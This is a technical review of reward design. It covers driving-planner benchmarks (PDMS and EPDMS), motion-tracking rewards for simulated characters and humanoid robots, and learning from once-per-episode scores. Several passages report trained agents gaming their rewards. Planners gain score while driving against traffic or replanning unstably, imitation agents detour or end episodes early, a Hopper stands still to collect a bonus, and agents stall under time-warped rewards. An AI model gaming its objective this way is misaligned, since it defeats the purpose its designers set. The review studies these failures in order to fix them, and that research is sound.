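In their tests, ordinary GRPO raised the progress score from 91.64 to 94.11 but lowered the collision-avoidance score from 94.83 to 93.87. With the fixed constant, collision avoidance rose to 97.32 and progress barely changed, at 91.94. The overall score was 85.61 before reinforcement learning, 88.65 with ordinary GRPO and 91.23 with the constant. AD-Memo's developers had kept the division to stop scenes with large errors from dominating training, but here those scenes contain the crashes, so it is useful to let them dominate.

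### Behaviour that PDMS leaves out

The best planners now score about as well on PDMS as people do. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 out of 100 for its camera-based planner, DrivoR, compared with 89.1 for PDM-Closed. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured 94.6 for the recorded human drivers and asked whether planners that gain on PDMS also drive better. They found that a change in behaviour may not affect the score because PDMS doesn't measure that behaviour, because a pass/fail threshold hides the change, or because the controller smooths it away before scoring.

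PDMS gives no weight to driving in the right direction. To test this, Zhu and colleagues shifted paths along the centre of the route sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, without changing the speeds. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted paths in which both passed the gates, made nearly equal progress and had identical TTC and comfort scores. The shifted paths travelled 8.80 metres against the traffic on average, yet the mean difference in PDMS was 0.000019. Making direction a gate would have lowered the shifted paths' scores by 0.797 on average.

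The pairs show that PDMS permits wrong-way driving, but not that training produces it. To test whether it does, Zhu and colleagues compared published planners before and after optimization on about 12,000 test scenes. They also measured heading jitter, which adds up the changes in how sharply the path turns from one half-second segment to the next. A steady bend has no jitter, while a path whose eight segments point alternately 0.1 radians left and 0.1 radians right has a jitter of 2.4.

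| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| DiffusionDrive, version 1 → 2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

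Both ReCogDrive models scored higher after reinforcement learning but followed the traffic direction less often and planned much less steady paths. (Qwen-Drive's small fall in direction compliance is within the statistical uncertainty.)

NoRD is the counterexample, because its score rose more than any other planner's while its direction compliance, lane keeping and jitter all improved. It also started from a much lower score and finished below ReCogDrive's starting score, so it had many ordinary mistakes to correct. Its progress rose because it passed the gates more often, and a failed gate sets progress to zero. The share of plans that passed rose from 81.7% to 92.3%, while progress among the passing plans hardly changed (0.846 to 0.847). The plans became slightly slower and shorter.

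A planner can drift towards wrong-way driving without further training. TOAD searches for better plans at test time by sampling variations of DrivoR's paths, keeping those with the highest predicted PDMS, sampling new variations around them, and repeating. On the harder scenes, one round of search raised the top candidate's actual PDMS by 0.008, but direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91.

### Pass marks and a forgiving controller

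Comfort accounts for a sixth of the weighted average, but it almost never affects the ranking of plans. The comfort check failed in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%). On the harder scenes, the two DiffusionDrive versions and the human drivers typically used only about a third of the permitted range, so a plan could become much rougher without losing points.

Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made Plan-R1's rides somewhat rougher. In simulations with non-reactive traffic, it raised the average peak in forward jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from 0.77 to 0.90 metres per second cubed. The comfort pass rate showed no statistically reliable change, and Plan-R1 improved overall because it left the road less often and planned steadier paths.

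Thresholds also produce many ties. DiffusionDrive version 2 generates 800 candidate paths per scene. In 274 of 450 hard scenes, several candidates with different amounts of jitter shared the top score. The tied groups averaged 147 candidates, and within them PDMS does not rank smooth paths above wobbly ones.

The comfort test would be stricter if it examined the planned path. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared. The simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20, because the controller didn't follow the plan's abrupt changes.

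To measure how much the wobble affects the score, Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive version 2's paths before simulating them. This removed 70% of the heading jitter on one set of scenes and 74% on another, while PDMS changed by −0.003 and +0.007, neither distinguishable from zero. The wobble therefore did not cause the planner's higher score. More likely, training changed the paths for other reasons, and nothing in the reward discouraged the resulting wobble.

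### Gains that reversed in closed loop

Real cars also have controllers, so a controller that compensates for a rough plan may be working as intended. Zhu and colleagues used WorldEngine, a closed-loop simulator, to test whether the gains depend on the controller. WorldEngine renders new camera images from the car's current position, and the planner replanned every half second for four seconds.

They carried out each planner's plans in two ways. In one, the LQR controller followed the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly at its planned position after half a second, at the planned speed. Each planner ran on the same 288 scenes, started with identical first plans, and drove in traffic that didn't react to it. The table shows how much optimization changed PDMS.

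| Planner | Change with the controller | Change with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

The gain became a loss for three of the five planners. With playback, Qwen-Drive left the road in 26 scenes before reinforcement learning and 111 after it, but with the controller it did so in 66 scenes before and 27 after.

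Repeated replanning caused the damage. When Zhu and colleagues held Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed for the full four seconds, switching from the controller to playback lowered its score by only 0.005. In earlier playback runs, 82.6% of its plans included a slowdown between half a second and one second ahead. But each new plan replaced the last before the slowdown arrived, and the new plan's predicted speed for the same moment was on average 2.2 metres per second higher. In one scene, the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road. NAVSIM cannot detect this failure because it scores one plan at a time.

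The experiment shows that these gains depend on how the car carries out its plans, but not that the planners learned to exploit the controller. Qwen-Drive's simulated car followed its plans more closely after reinforcement learning, which doesn't fit the idea that the controller was correcting increasingly rough plans. Playback is also less realistic than the controller in one respect, because it moves the car without simulating steering or acceleration, so a planner that fails only in playback may be fine in a real car.

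The scenes were also unusual, because the WorldEngine developers had selected ones where another planner failed. Zhu and colleagues tested only published models, so they can't tell how the results would vary with retraining. Showing that this is reward gaming would require training the same planner with and without the controller in the scoring loop.

### Adding the missing terms

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes NAVSIM's second version, whose score is the Extended PDMS, or EPDMS:

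EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

DDC and TLC are new gates for driving direction and traffic lights. LK is lane keeping, and HC tests comfort over the recorded past and the simulated future together. EC, extended comfort, compares two successive plans and fails if the motions they produce differ too much. *PriorEye* (2026) explains that the scorer does not penalize a violation if the human driver committed it too, for example by crossing a line to get around a parked van.

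The second version also tests recovery. After scoring the first plan, it scores new plans from synthetic scenes that start at various positions near where the first plan could have ended. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the weight of each follow-up scene, before scaling the weights to sum to 1, as

e^(−d² / 0.2)

where d is the distance in metres between the first plan's endpoint and the follow-up's start. A scene 0.3 metres away gets a weight of 0.64, and one a metre away gets 0.007. The scorer multiplies the first score by the weighted average of the follow-up scores, so a plan that scores 0.8 and leads to follow-ups averaging 0.5 gets 0.4.

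Adding a term to the score seems to protect the behaviour it measures. When TOAD searched for a high predicted EPDMS, direction compliance rose slightly, from 0.9933 to 0.9944 on the original scenes. But this version of TOAD also used a different trained model and different weights, so the rise may not be due to the added term alone.

Rescoring the existing plans with EPDMS shrank the gains, but most stayed positive. ReCogDrive-2B's gain fell from 0.042 to 0.019, and DiffusionDrive's from 0.029 to a statistically uncertain 0.003. On the much more demanding full two-stage test, ReCogDrive-2B and 8B each changed by −0.008 and Qwen-Drive by +0.003, all within the uncertainty, while NoRD kept a gain of 0.079.

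The extra terms don't explain all of this difference. The three planners' gains had already disappeared in the first stage of the two-stage test, where even the original scenes are rendered artificially.

EPDMS also has thresholds. A car can drive just under two metres against oncoming traffic within a second without lowering its direction score, and the top score was still tied in 269 of the 450 hard scenes. EPDMS also has more gates than PDMS, so more plans get a reward of zero. This makes it a better test but a harder reward to learn from, as the results for GRPO on the gated score suggest.

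### Continuous comfort and human anchors

Replacing the comfort pass mark with a continuous value removes the flat region in the score. Zhu and colleagues tried three such formulas on DiffusionDrive's existing plans. Version 2 stayed ahead of version 1 under all three, keeping 65% to 98% of its lead. The formulas measure the simulated car's motion, so they can't penalize a wobble that the controller has already removed. Scoring the planned path directly would penalize that wobble, but it might also penalize plans that the car can follow without trouble.

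Anchoring a planner to human driving has had mixed results. NoRD chooses only from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, and TOAD's search penalizes discomfort and moving too far from an anchor path. Both kept their gains under playback. After ten rounds on the harder scenes, TOAD's penalized search also chose paths with better direction compliance than the highest-scoring candidates (0.931 against 0.906). But Qwen-Drive's reward includes distance from the recorded path, and its gain reversed by more than any other planner's. The anchor may have limited its jitter, which rose by only 0.07, but penalizing each plan separately doesn't stop successive plans from raising the speed. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that anchoring protected NoRD and TOAD, since no one has trained the same planners without it.

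### Rechecking the score after training

Zhu and colleagues recommend retesting the score on the plans that optimization produces. A score can rank existing planners well, as PDMS did when eight planners were compared with closed-loop driving, but still fail to reflect how a planner behaves after being trained to maximize it. They recommend changing one behaviour at a time to see whether the score changes, then comparing the planner before and after training in closed loop, using more than one way of carrying out its plans.

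This takes much more work than adding a term to a formula, and it finds problems without fixing them. Extended comfort may give a warning with less work, since it needs only two successive plans. On the original scenes of the two-stage test, it fell for the three planners whose gains reversed under playback: from 0.764 to 0.329 for ReCogDrive-2B, from 0.769 to 0.204 for ReCogDrive-8B and from 0.813 to 0.342 for Qwen-Drive. For NoRD, it rose from 0.604 to 0.653. Four planners are too few to establish a rule, but disagreement between successive plans also sent Qwen-Drive off the road.

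## Simulated characters and robots rewarded for tracking a reference motion

A motion tracker controls a simulated body or a robot so that it copies a recorded movement, such as a person's walk or backflip. The recording gives the poses but not the forces that produce them, so the tracker has to learn by trial and error how to move without falling over. It learns in closed loop, because each pose depends on the ones before it. A fall can also end the rollout, so the rollout's length depends on the tracker's behaviour. This creates incentives that don't arise when a model outputs a forecast or planned path of fixed length.

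### Exponentials of tracking errors

Many current trackers build on the reward that Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, used for simulated characters. Their policy chooses target angles for the joints 30 times a second. At each step it earns

r = 0.65 × e^(−2P) + 0.1 × e^(−0.1V) + 0.15 × e^(−40E) + 0.1 × e^(−10C)

P is the sum of squared errors in the joints' orientations, and V is the sum of squared errors in their velocities. E is the sum of squared distances between the hands and feet and their recorded positions, and C is the squared distance between the body's centre of mass and its recorded position, with all distances in metres. A step that matches the reference exactly earns 1. The trajectory reward is the discounted sum of the step rewards.

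The exponentials keep each term between 0 and 1 and level off when errors are large. If one hand is 10 centimetres off and the other hand and the feet are exact, the third exponential is 0.67. At 30 centimetres it is 0.03. Beyond that it barely changes, so it provides little guidance for correcting a badly misplaced hand.

Training uses PPO and bases each action's advantage on its reward-to-go, so a stumble lowers the credit for earlier steps but not for those after the recovery.

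Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, use a similar reward for humanoid robots. They average the squared errors over selected body parts, separately for position, orientation, velocity and rotation speed, and add up four terms of the form

e^(−average squared error / σ²)

where σ is a typical size for that error. They then subtract penalties for exceeding joint limits, changing commands abruptly and hitting the robot's own body. The tracker in *PHUMA* (2025) also combines exponentials with penalties for abrupt commands. Its height term is much stricter than DeepMimic's centre-of-mass term. An error of 10 centimetres in the height of the robot's root (its central body part) reduces that term to 0.37.

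In the 2018 reward, a character that copies every pose perfectly but stands half a metre to one side earns only 0.76 per step. Real robots almost inevitably drift a little, so Liao and colleagues shift and turn the recorded motion to align it with the robot before comparing most body parts. A designer can add a separate term for the robot's global position. *SONIC* (2025) also tracks motion locally, and counts a failure when the height of the root, a hand or a foot is off by more than 25 centimetres.

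A character can copy a motion without achieving the motion's purpose. Peng and colleagues trained a character to throw a ball at a target. With only the tracking reward, it hit the target in 5% of trials. With only a reward for hitting the target, it succeeded in 93%, but it did so by running at the target with the ball, which the designers didn't want. With both rewards, weighted 0.7 for tracking and 0.3 for hitting the target, it threw the ball and succeeded in 75% of trials.

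### When it pays to fall

Suppose an episode lasts up to 100 steps but ends early if the body falls. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward per step | Stays up for 100 steps | Falls at step 10 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 50 | 5 | Stay up |
| −0.5 | −50 | −5 | Fall |

The two rewards differ only by a constant of 1 per step. If every episode lasted 100 steps, the constant would change all totals equally and wouldn't affect which behaviour was best. But when the agent can end the episode early, the constant favours either surviving or quitting, depending on whether it is added or subtracted.

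Exponential tracking terms are always positive, so they favour staying up. A reward equal to the negative displacement error at every step would favour an early crash. Penalties can create the same problem in a tracker if they outweigh the positive terms, which is most likely early in training. A designer can add a penalty for falling, but it has to be large enough, which means more than 45 in the example with −0.5 per step.

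Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied this bias in adversarial imitation, where a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. If D is the probability the discriminator gives to a step being the expert's, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive.

In one example, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. A second agent returns from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. For a discriminator that perfectly separates the two behaviours, D is 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. The corresponding rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour. The detour scores higher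 because the move back has no penalty and lets the agent collect the first reward twice.

One experiment used an untrained discriminator that output D = 0.5 at every step, giving the agent a constant reward of 0.69 per step. The agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. With this reward, it reached about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score. It had no demonstrations to learn from, yet it beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward describes the expert's behaviour.

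The same positive reward failed completely when a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, even with 600 demonstrations. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's clumsy steps from the demonstrations. As a result, agents commonly learned to end the episode early.

Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, where most methods implicitly use zero. If experts finish quickly, being finished looks like expert behaviour and earns a high reward. The state after a fall earns a low reward if experts rarely fall. With this change, the arm learned its tasks quickly from human demonstrations. In the table's second row, a reward of −0.5 for each of the 90 steps after the fall would bring the total to −50, the same as for staying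 up.

### Ending episodes early and starting them anywhere

Peng and colleagues end an episode when a body part such as the head or torso touches the ground, and the character earns nothing for the remaining time. Because their step rewards are positive, falling lowers the character's total reward. Ending the episode also changes the training data. Without early termination, most early experience would consist of a character struggling on the ground, and the policy would learn little from it about how to do a backflip.

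Reference state initialization starts each episode at a random point in the recording, with the character already in the right pose and moving at the right speed. If every episode of a flip started on the ground, the character would have to learn the jump before the landing. But a jump without a good landing earns less reward than not jumping, so training would discourage the first attempts. Starting some episodes in mid-air lets the character learn to land, and find that the later part of the flip earns a high reward, before it can jump.

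To test the two methods, they removed one at a time. The table gives returns as a share of the maximum. In these tests, every character started from the same fixed state and early termination was off.

| Training | Backflip | Sideflip | Spinkick | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 0.791 | 0.823 | 0.848 | 0.980 |
| Fixed start | 0.730 | 0.717 | 0.858 | 0.981 |
| No early termination | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.974 |

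Most of these results come from a single training run, but early termination has a large effect on the three acrobatic skills. Without early termination, a character can end up lying on the ground and miming the motion. The joint terms make up three-quarters of the maximum reward, and a character can earn part of that without standing up.

The scores understate the harm done by the fixed start. With it, the character never learned the backflip and only made a small backward hop while staying upright, yet the hop earned 92% as much reward as the full method's backflip. Most of the hop's poses are close enough to the backflip's to score well, and an average over steps gives no extra weight to the moment when the body should be upside down.

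Recent trackers keep both methods in changed forms. Liao and colleagues end an episode when the height or tilt of the robot's main body is too far from the recording, or when a hand or foot is at the wrong height. To start more episodes in the difficult parts of the motion, they divide the recording into one-second sections and weight each section by how often episodes starting there fail. Each weight also includes part of the failure rates of later sections, because a mistake often comes shortly before the fall. For example, if three sections have failure rates of 0, 0 and 0.8, and the influence halves with each second, their weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. They also choose some starting points uniformly so that the policy doesn't forget the easy sections.

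In *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) start each episode at a random keyframe, one of a few important poses such as take-off or landing. Their reward includes a termination term with a weight of −200.

### Time limits that are not failures

An episode can also end because the training program stops it. Peng and colleagues treat walking as an endless task, but train it in episodes of at most 20 seconds. A fall ends the rewards for good, whereas a walker that reaches the time limit could have kept walking.

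Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show how to tell the learning algorithm the difference. PPO's second network, which predicts returns, learns from targets. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the target is

r, if the task really ended

r + γ × predicted value of s′, otherwise, including at a time limit

Bootstrapping means using the network's prediction in place of rewards the agent has not yet collected. Suppose a walker earns 0.5 per step and could walk forever, with γ = 0.99. The true value of every state is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. In the middle of an episode, the target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 50 = 50. If the program treats the time limit as a failure, the target for the last step is only 0.5, although the walker may be in the same pose. The network can't fit both targets, so it learns a value in between.

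The conflict can get worse as the agent improves, because a better agent reaches the time limit more often. In several simulated tasks, ordinary PPO learned well at first and then levelled off. With no discounting it often became unstable, and one Hopper agent learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying alive. Pardo and colleagues also tested an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Larger stores slowed learning badly when the algorithm treated time limits as real endings, but the size of the store made almost no difference with bootstrapping.

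Another Hopper agent, trained in episodes of only 200 steps with bootstrapping at the limit, learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. But bootstrapping depends on accurate predictions, and short episodes from a single starting point may never show the agent the states it needs to predict. Random starting points help with this too.

Some tasks end at a fixed time, and the agent then needs the remaining time as an input. A Hopper agent with this input learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step episode. This is the right behaviour for covering the most distance in 300 steps, but a robot that has to keep walking would fall if it did the same. In a tracker, the policy usually receives the current position in the recording, which for a single backflip already indicates how much of the motion remains.

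### A correct movement at the wrong time

Most tracking rewards compare the body with the recorded pose at the same moment. A character that runs perfectly at 3 metres per second but starts 0.2 seconds late is 0.6 metres behind the recording at every step, which reduces the centre-of-mass term in the 2018 reward to 0.03 of its maximum. Moving the recording to the character's position removes this error, but the arms and legs are still 0.2 seconds behind. Ending episodes when the hands or feet are at the wrong height can make the problem worse, because a late jump may count as a failure.

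A robot whose motors are weaker than a person's muscles may be unable to keep the reference motion's original timing. Peng and colleagues listed the fixed timing as a limitation of their method because it also restricts how a character can recover from a push.

One remedy is to change the timing of the recording before training. In *Dense Temporal Motion Retargeting for Legged Robots*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) search in simulation for motor commands and a playback speed at every control step. A penalty on slowing down keeps the motion close to its original speed. They processed 999 clips of human motion for four humanoid robots, and the more dynamic kinds of motion had to be slowed more. The table gives the median error in millimetres, using a measure that ignores differences in timing.

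| Robot | Original timing | Adjusted motion and timing |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 93.2 | 74.1 |
| R1 | 75.9 | 70.4 |
| H1-2 | 141.2 | 127.4 |
| T1 | 117.7 | 101.2 |

The method also adapts the motion to the robot's physics, so timing may not explain the whole improvement. But Kim and colleagues found that allowing larger timing changes made the result more precise, which suggests that timing explains part of the improvement.

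Huang and colleagues let the policy control the clock. They first train a tracker at a fixed speed, then freeze it and add two small networks, one that speeds up or slows down the recording and one that corrects the robot's actions. The reward checks the robot's global position only at keyframes. Their simulated tests used jumps and racket strokes with altered distances or heights:

| Training | Success | Global error at keyframes | Error in body shape |
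|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clock | 85.7% | 200.4 mm | 43.4 mm |
| Variable clock from the start, fixed in the test | 88.0% | 208.1 mm | 45.3 mm |
| Variable clock and action correction added later | 86.8% | 94.8 mm | 30.3 mm |

Adding the two networks halved the global error but hardly changed the success rate. A run counts as successful unless the average body error exceeds one metre at some keyframe. On a real robot, the full method succeeded in 28 of 30 trials with the larger alterations, compared with 22 of 30 for the fixed clock. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the clock from that of the action correction.

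An adjustable clock also gives the policy a new way to game the reward. If step rewards are positive, the policy could hold the recording at an easy pose and keep collecting rewards. Huang and colleagues prevent a complete stop by limiting how much the policy can slow the clock. *PhaseSync-Exo* (2026) slows a walking reference when the robot falls behind, but also pulls the reference back towards the person's own rhythm so that the delay doesn't keep growing.

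Another approach is to look for the best match between the two sequences instead of comparing them at the same time steps. Methods such as dynamic time warping can match several steps of one sequence to a single step of the other, as long as the order stays the same. If the recorded positions are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the robot's are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, the errors at each time step add up to 4. With dynamic time warping, only the final position is wrong, for a total of 1. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) uses dynamic time warping to evaluate robots that can't match the timing of their references.

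Time warping can encourage stalling when it is used as a training reward. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which an agent that stops at the second subgoal earns as much as one that completes the task. They also show that matching that ignores order can give the full reward to a run that visits the subgoals backwards. If each moment of a run must be matched to one at nearly the same time in the reference, a slow run that never finishes can earn more than a complete one.

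Their own reward, ORCA, measures whether the agent has covered the frames of a demonstration in order. Let Pₜ,ⱼ be a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the agent matches frame j at time t. The coverage of the first j frames is

Cₜ,ⱼ = the larger of Cₜ₋₁,ⱼ and Cₜ,ⱼ₋₁ × Pₜ,ⱼ

The reward at each step is the coverage of all frames before the last, multiplied by how closely the agent currently matches the last frame. An agent that waits at an early frame earns little because it leaves the later frames uncovered. An agent that finishes late keeps its coverage and loses only the rewards it could have collected by finishing sooner.

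When the demonstrations' timing didn't match the agent's, ORCA raised the average score on simulated robot-arm tasks to 0.50 of the expert's, from 0.11 with the best frame-matching method. On simulated humanoid tasks, it raised the average return from 6.55 to 43.3. But an agent trained on ORCA can learn to rush through most frames and match a few essential ones poorly. Huey and colleagues therefore first train the agent with a time-based reward that teaches it to spend equal time on each part of the demonstration, then switch to ORCA.

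## Simulated control tasks that give one score per episode

In a standard simulated control task, such as making the one-legged Hopper move forward, the simulator gives a reward at every step. Researchers can make the task harder by withholding these rewards and giving their sum at the end of the episode. The body, the physics and the total reward for each episode stay the same, so any drop in performance comes from the missing information. Researchers still know the true step rewards, so they can check whether a method recovers them.

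Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, tested their method on several tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator that give one total score per episode. An agent can learn from this total alone by policy gradient, which gives every step the same credit. But Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, point out that if good behaviour is hard to find by chance, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with episode length. The alternative is to estimate a reward for each step.

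### Recovering step rewards by regression

Suppose the score is a sum and there are only two actions, A and B, with unknown rewards a and b. One run uses A three times and B once and scores 5. Another uses A once and B three times and scores 7. Then

3a + b = 5 and a + 3b = 7

so a = 1 and b = 2. If the rewards are partly random, the equations no longer hold exactly, and the learner picks the step rewards that minimize the squared difference between predicted and actual scores over all past runs.

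If every run had used A and B equally often, the agent could learn only a + b from the scores, so it has to vary its behaviour to learn the value of each action.

Efroni and colleagues combine this regression with two ways of exploring. An optimistic agent chooses the policy that would be best if the uncertain rewards were as high as the data plausibly allow. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of rewards at random and acts as if it were true. The paper measures both by regret, the total amount by which the agent's expected returns over K episodes fall short of the best policy's.

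The guarantees assume S states, A actions and H steps per episode, with independent rewards between 0 and 1 that do not depend on the time step. The bounds below leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Knows how the environment responds | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | yes | S A H √K |
| Thompson sampling | yes | (S A)^1.5 × H √K |
| Thompson sampling for rewards, optimism for the environment | no | S² A^1.5 × H^1.5 × √K |

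All three bounds grow with √K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√K, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. The optimistic method has the best bound, but finding its policy is computationally hard. Thompson sampling avoids that problem, but its bound is √(SA) times as large, so with 10 states and 4 actions it would need 40 times as many episodes to guarantee the same average shortfall.

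The regression uses the states and actions that actually occurred, so errors in the agent's model of the environment don't distort its reward estimates.

### How much a single total hides

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study learning from a fixed set of recorded runs. They assume that step rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the recordings include the best policy's actions often enough, and that the learner's models can represent the true rewards and values. Under these assumptions, coming within ε of the best return takes about H⁴/ε² runs, and no method can do better in general. With step rewards, the known lower limit is H³/ε² runs.

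The return can be as large as the horizon H, so keeping the error to a fixed percentage of that maximum takes a number of runs proportional to H² when the learner receives only the total reward, and to at least H when it receives the reward at each step. The worst case in the proof is a chain with a single state at each step and two actions, so the extra runs are not needed for exploring or for learning how the environment behaves.

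In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into m equal segments and give the learner the total reward for each one. They credit the idea to earlier work on "bagged rewards", which proposed a transformer-based algorithm but gave no theoretical guarantees. In their analysis, more frequent totals do not improve the best achievable regret, which does not depend on m.

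A run that repeats one action 100 times shows why this is possible. Suppose the reward at each step has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the total then has a standard deviation of 10, so dividing the total by 100 gives the action's average reward to within about 0.1, which is as accurate as averaging 100 separately observed rewards. Du and colleagues design their algorithm to choose informative runs, which improves on the earlier regret bound by a factor of √H when each episode gives one total.

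Different assumptions probably explain much of the gap between this result and Ren and Xie's, which has an extra factor of H. In the segment model, each step adds independent noise, so the variance of the total grows in proportion to H. Ren and Xie allow any label between 0 and H that is correct on average, so its variance can grow with H². Their learner also can't choose which runs to observe.

### Exploring with only the final total

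In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study agents that collect their own data in environments too large for a table of every state and action. The number of episodes their algorithm needs depends on coverability, which measures how well a single set of experience could cover everything the candidate policies might do. With coverability C, d model parameters and total returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs about C × d × H³/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode and ε is the allowed shortfall from the best possible return. This is within a factor of about H of the number needed by a comparable algorithm that receives a reward at each step.

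The algorithm fits the step rewards and the predicted returns together. Fitting the rewards first and then exploring with them can fail, because an agent guided by a wrong reward model may keep visiting states where it learns nothing that would correct the model. In the worst case, the agent never learns a good policy.

Chen and colleagues also found a two-step problem where about d²/ε² episodes are enough if the agent sees the reward for each step, but the number needed grows exponentially with d if it sees only their sum. This holds even though the agent knows exactly how the environment responds.

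The proof shows that the problem is as hard as a known search problem in which the reward is constant unless an action lies close to an unknown direction in d dimensions, so most attempts give no information about that direction. With step rewards, an algorithm can avoid this search by using the simple form of the reward function.

### When the score is not a sum

Regression can assign the wrong rewards if the score isn't a sum. Suppose action A always causes an error of 1 and action B an error of 3, and the score is minus the largest error in the run. The two runs from the first example both contain B, so both score −3. The regression equations become

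3a + b = −3 and a + 3b = −3

and their solution is a = b = −0.75. The estimates make the two actions look equally bad and predict −3 for a run that uses only A, which would actually score −1. If the learner observes such a run, its estimates start to favour A, but no pair of step rewards fits all three scores. A designer who can see each error could reward changes in the maximum instead, but this learner sees only the final score.

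A score that requires every step to succeed is harder to learn from. Suppose that each of 20 steps offers one right action and one wrong one, and a run scores 1 only if every choice is right. A random run succeeds about once in a million attempts, and every other run scores 0, whether it contains one mistake or twenty. If the learner could see a score for each step, a single run would reveal the whole answer, because the learner could switch every action marked wrong.

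Ren and Xie prove that, for scores of this kind, learning from recorded runs can require a number of runs that grows as 2^H. At H = 20, by their bound, guaranteeing an expected shortfall below 1/8 takes more than 260,000 runs. They also identify scores that are not sums but can still be learned efficiently. For these, different step rewards must produce clearly different scores, and the score must be computable one step at a time, backwards from the end. The all-success score meets only the second condition.

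### A thumbs up or down per episode

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study an agent that learns only whether each run was good or bad. They assume that a known procedure describes each run by a list of numbers, and that a weighted sum z of these numbers determines the probability of a good label:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

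The weights are unknown, and the agent estimates them from past labels. With finitely many states and actions, its regret again grows with √K.

The best policy may need to remember what happened earlier in the episode. Suppose z is a running total and one step remains, in which the agent can either keep z as it is or gamble, adding or subtracting 2 with equal chance. Gambling raises the probability of a good label from 5% to 14% if z = −3, but lowers it from 95% to 86% if z = +3. Searching over all policies with memory can be too slow, so Chatterji and colleagues also give an algorithm that runs faster. It requires z to be a sum over steps and the agent to be able to explore everything that affects z. Its regret also grows somewhat more quickly with the number of episodes than the regret of the full search.

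With good-or-bad labels, Du and colleagues found that dividing the episode into segments helps enormously. Their agent uses the labels to estimate the hidden rewards and maximizes the sum of those rewards, not the probability of a good label. The regret bound contains the factor

e^(H × r / 2m)

where r is the largest possible size of a step reward. For H × r = 20, the factor is:

| Segments per episode | Factor in the regret bound |
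|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 148 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 2.7 |

A lower bound with nearly the same exponent shows that no algorithm can avoid this growth. It occurs because the probability curve is flat at its ends. Runs with hidden totals of 9 and 10 receive a good label 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, respectively, so telling them apart takes a huge number of labels. If each run is divided into ten equal segments that are labeled separately, the segment totals are 0.9 and 1.0, and the probabilities are 71.1% and 73.1%. Smaller segments thus keep the totals in the range where a difference in quality noticeably changes the probability of a good label.

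### RUDDER: rewarding changes in the predicted return

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) replaces a delayed score with a reward for each step. It trains an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it, on completed episodes. After every step, the network predicts the episode's final return from everything that has happened so far. The reward for a step is the change in this prediction.

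Suppose an agent earns 1 for opening a door and needs a key to do so:

| Event | Predicted return afterwards | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the first room | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Picks up the key | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Wastes time in a corner | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Opens the door | 1.0 | 0.4 |

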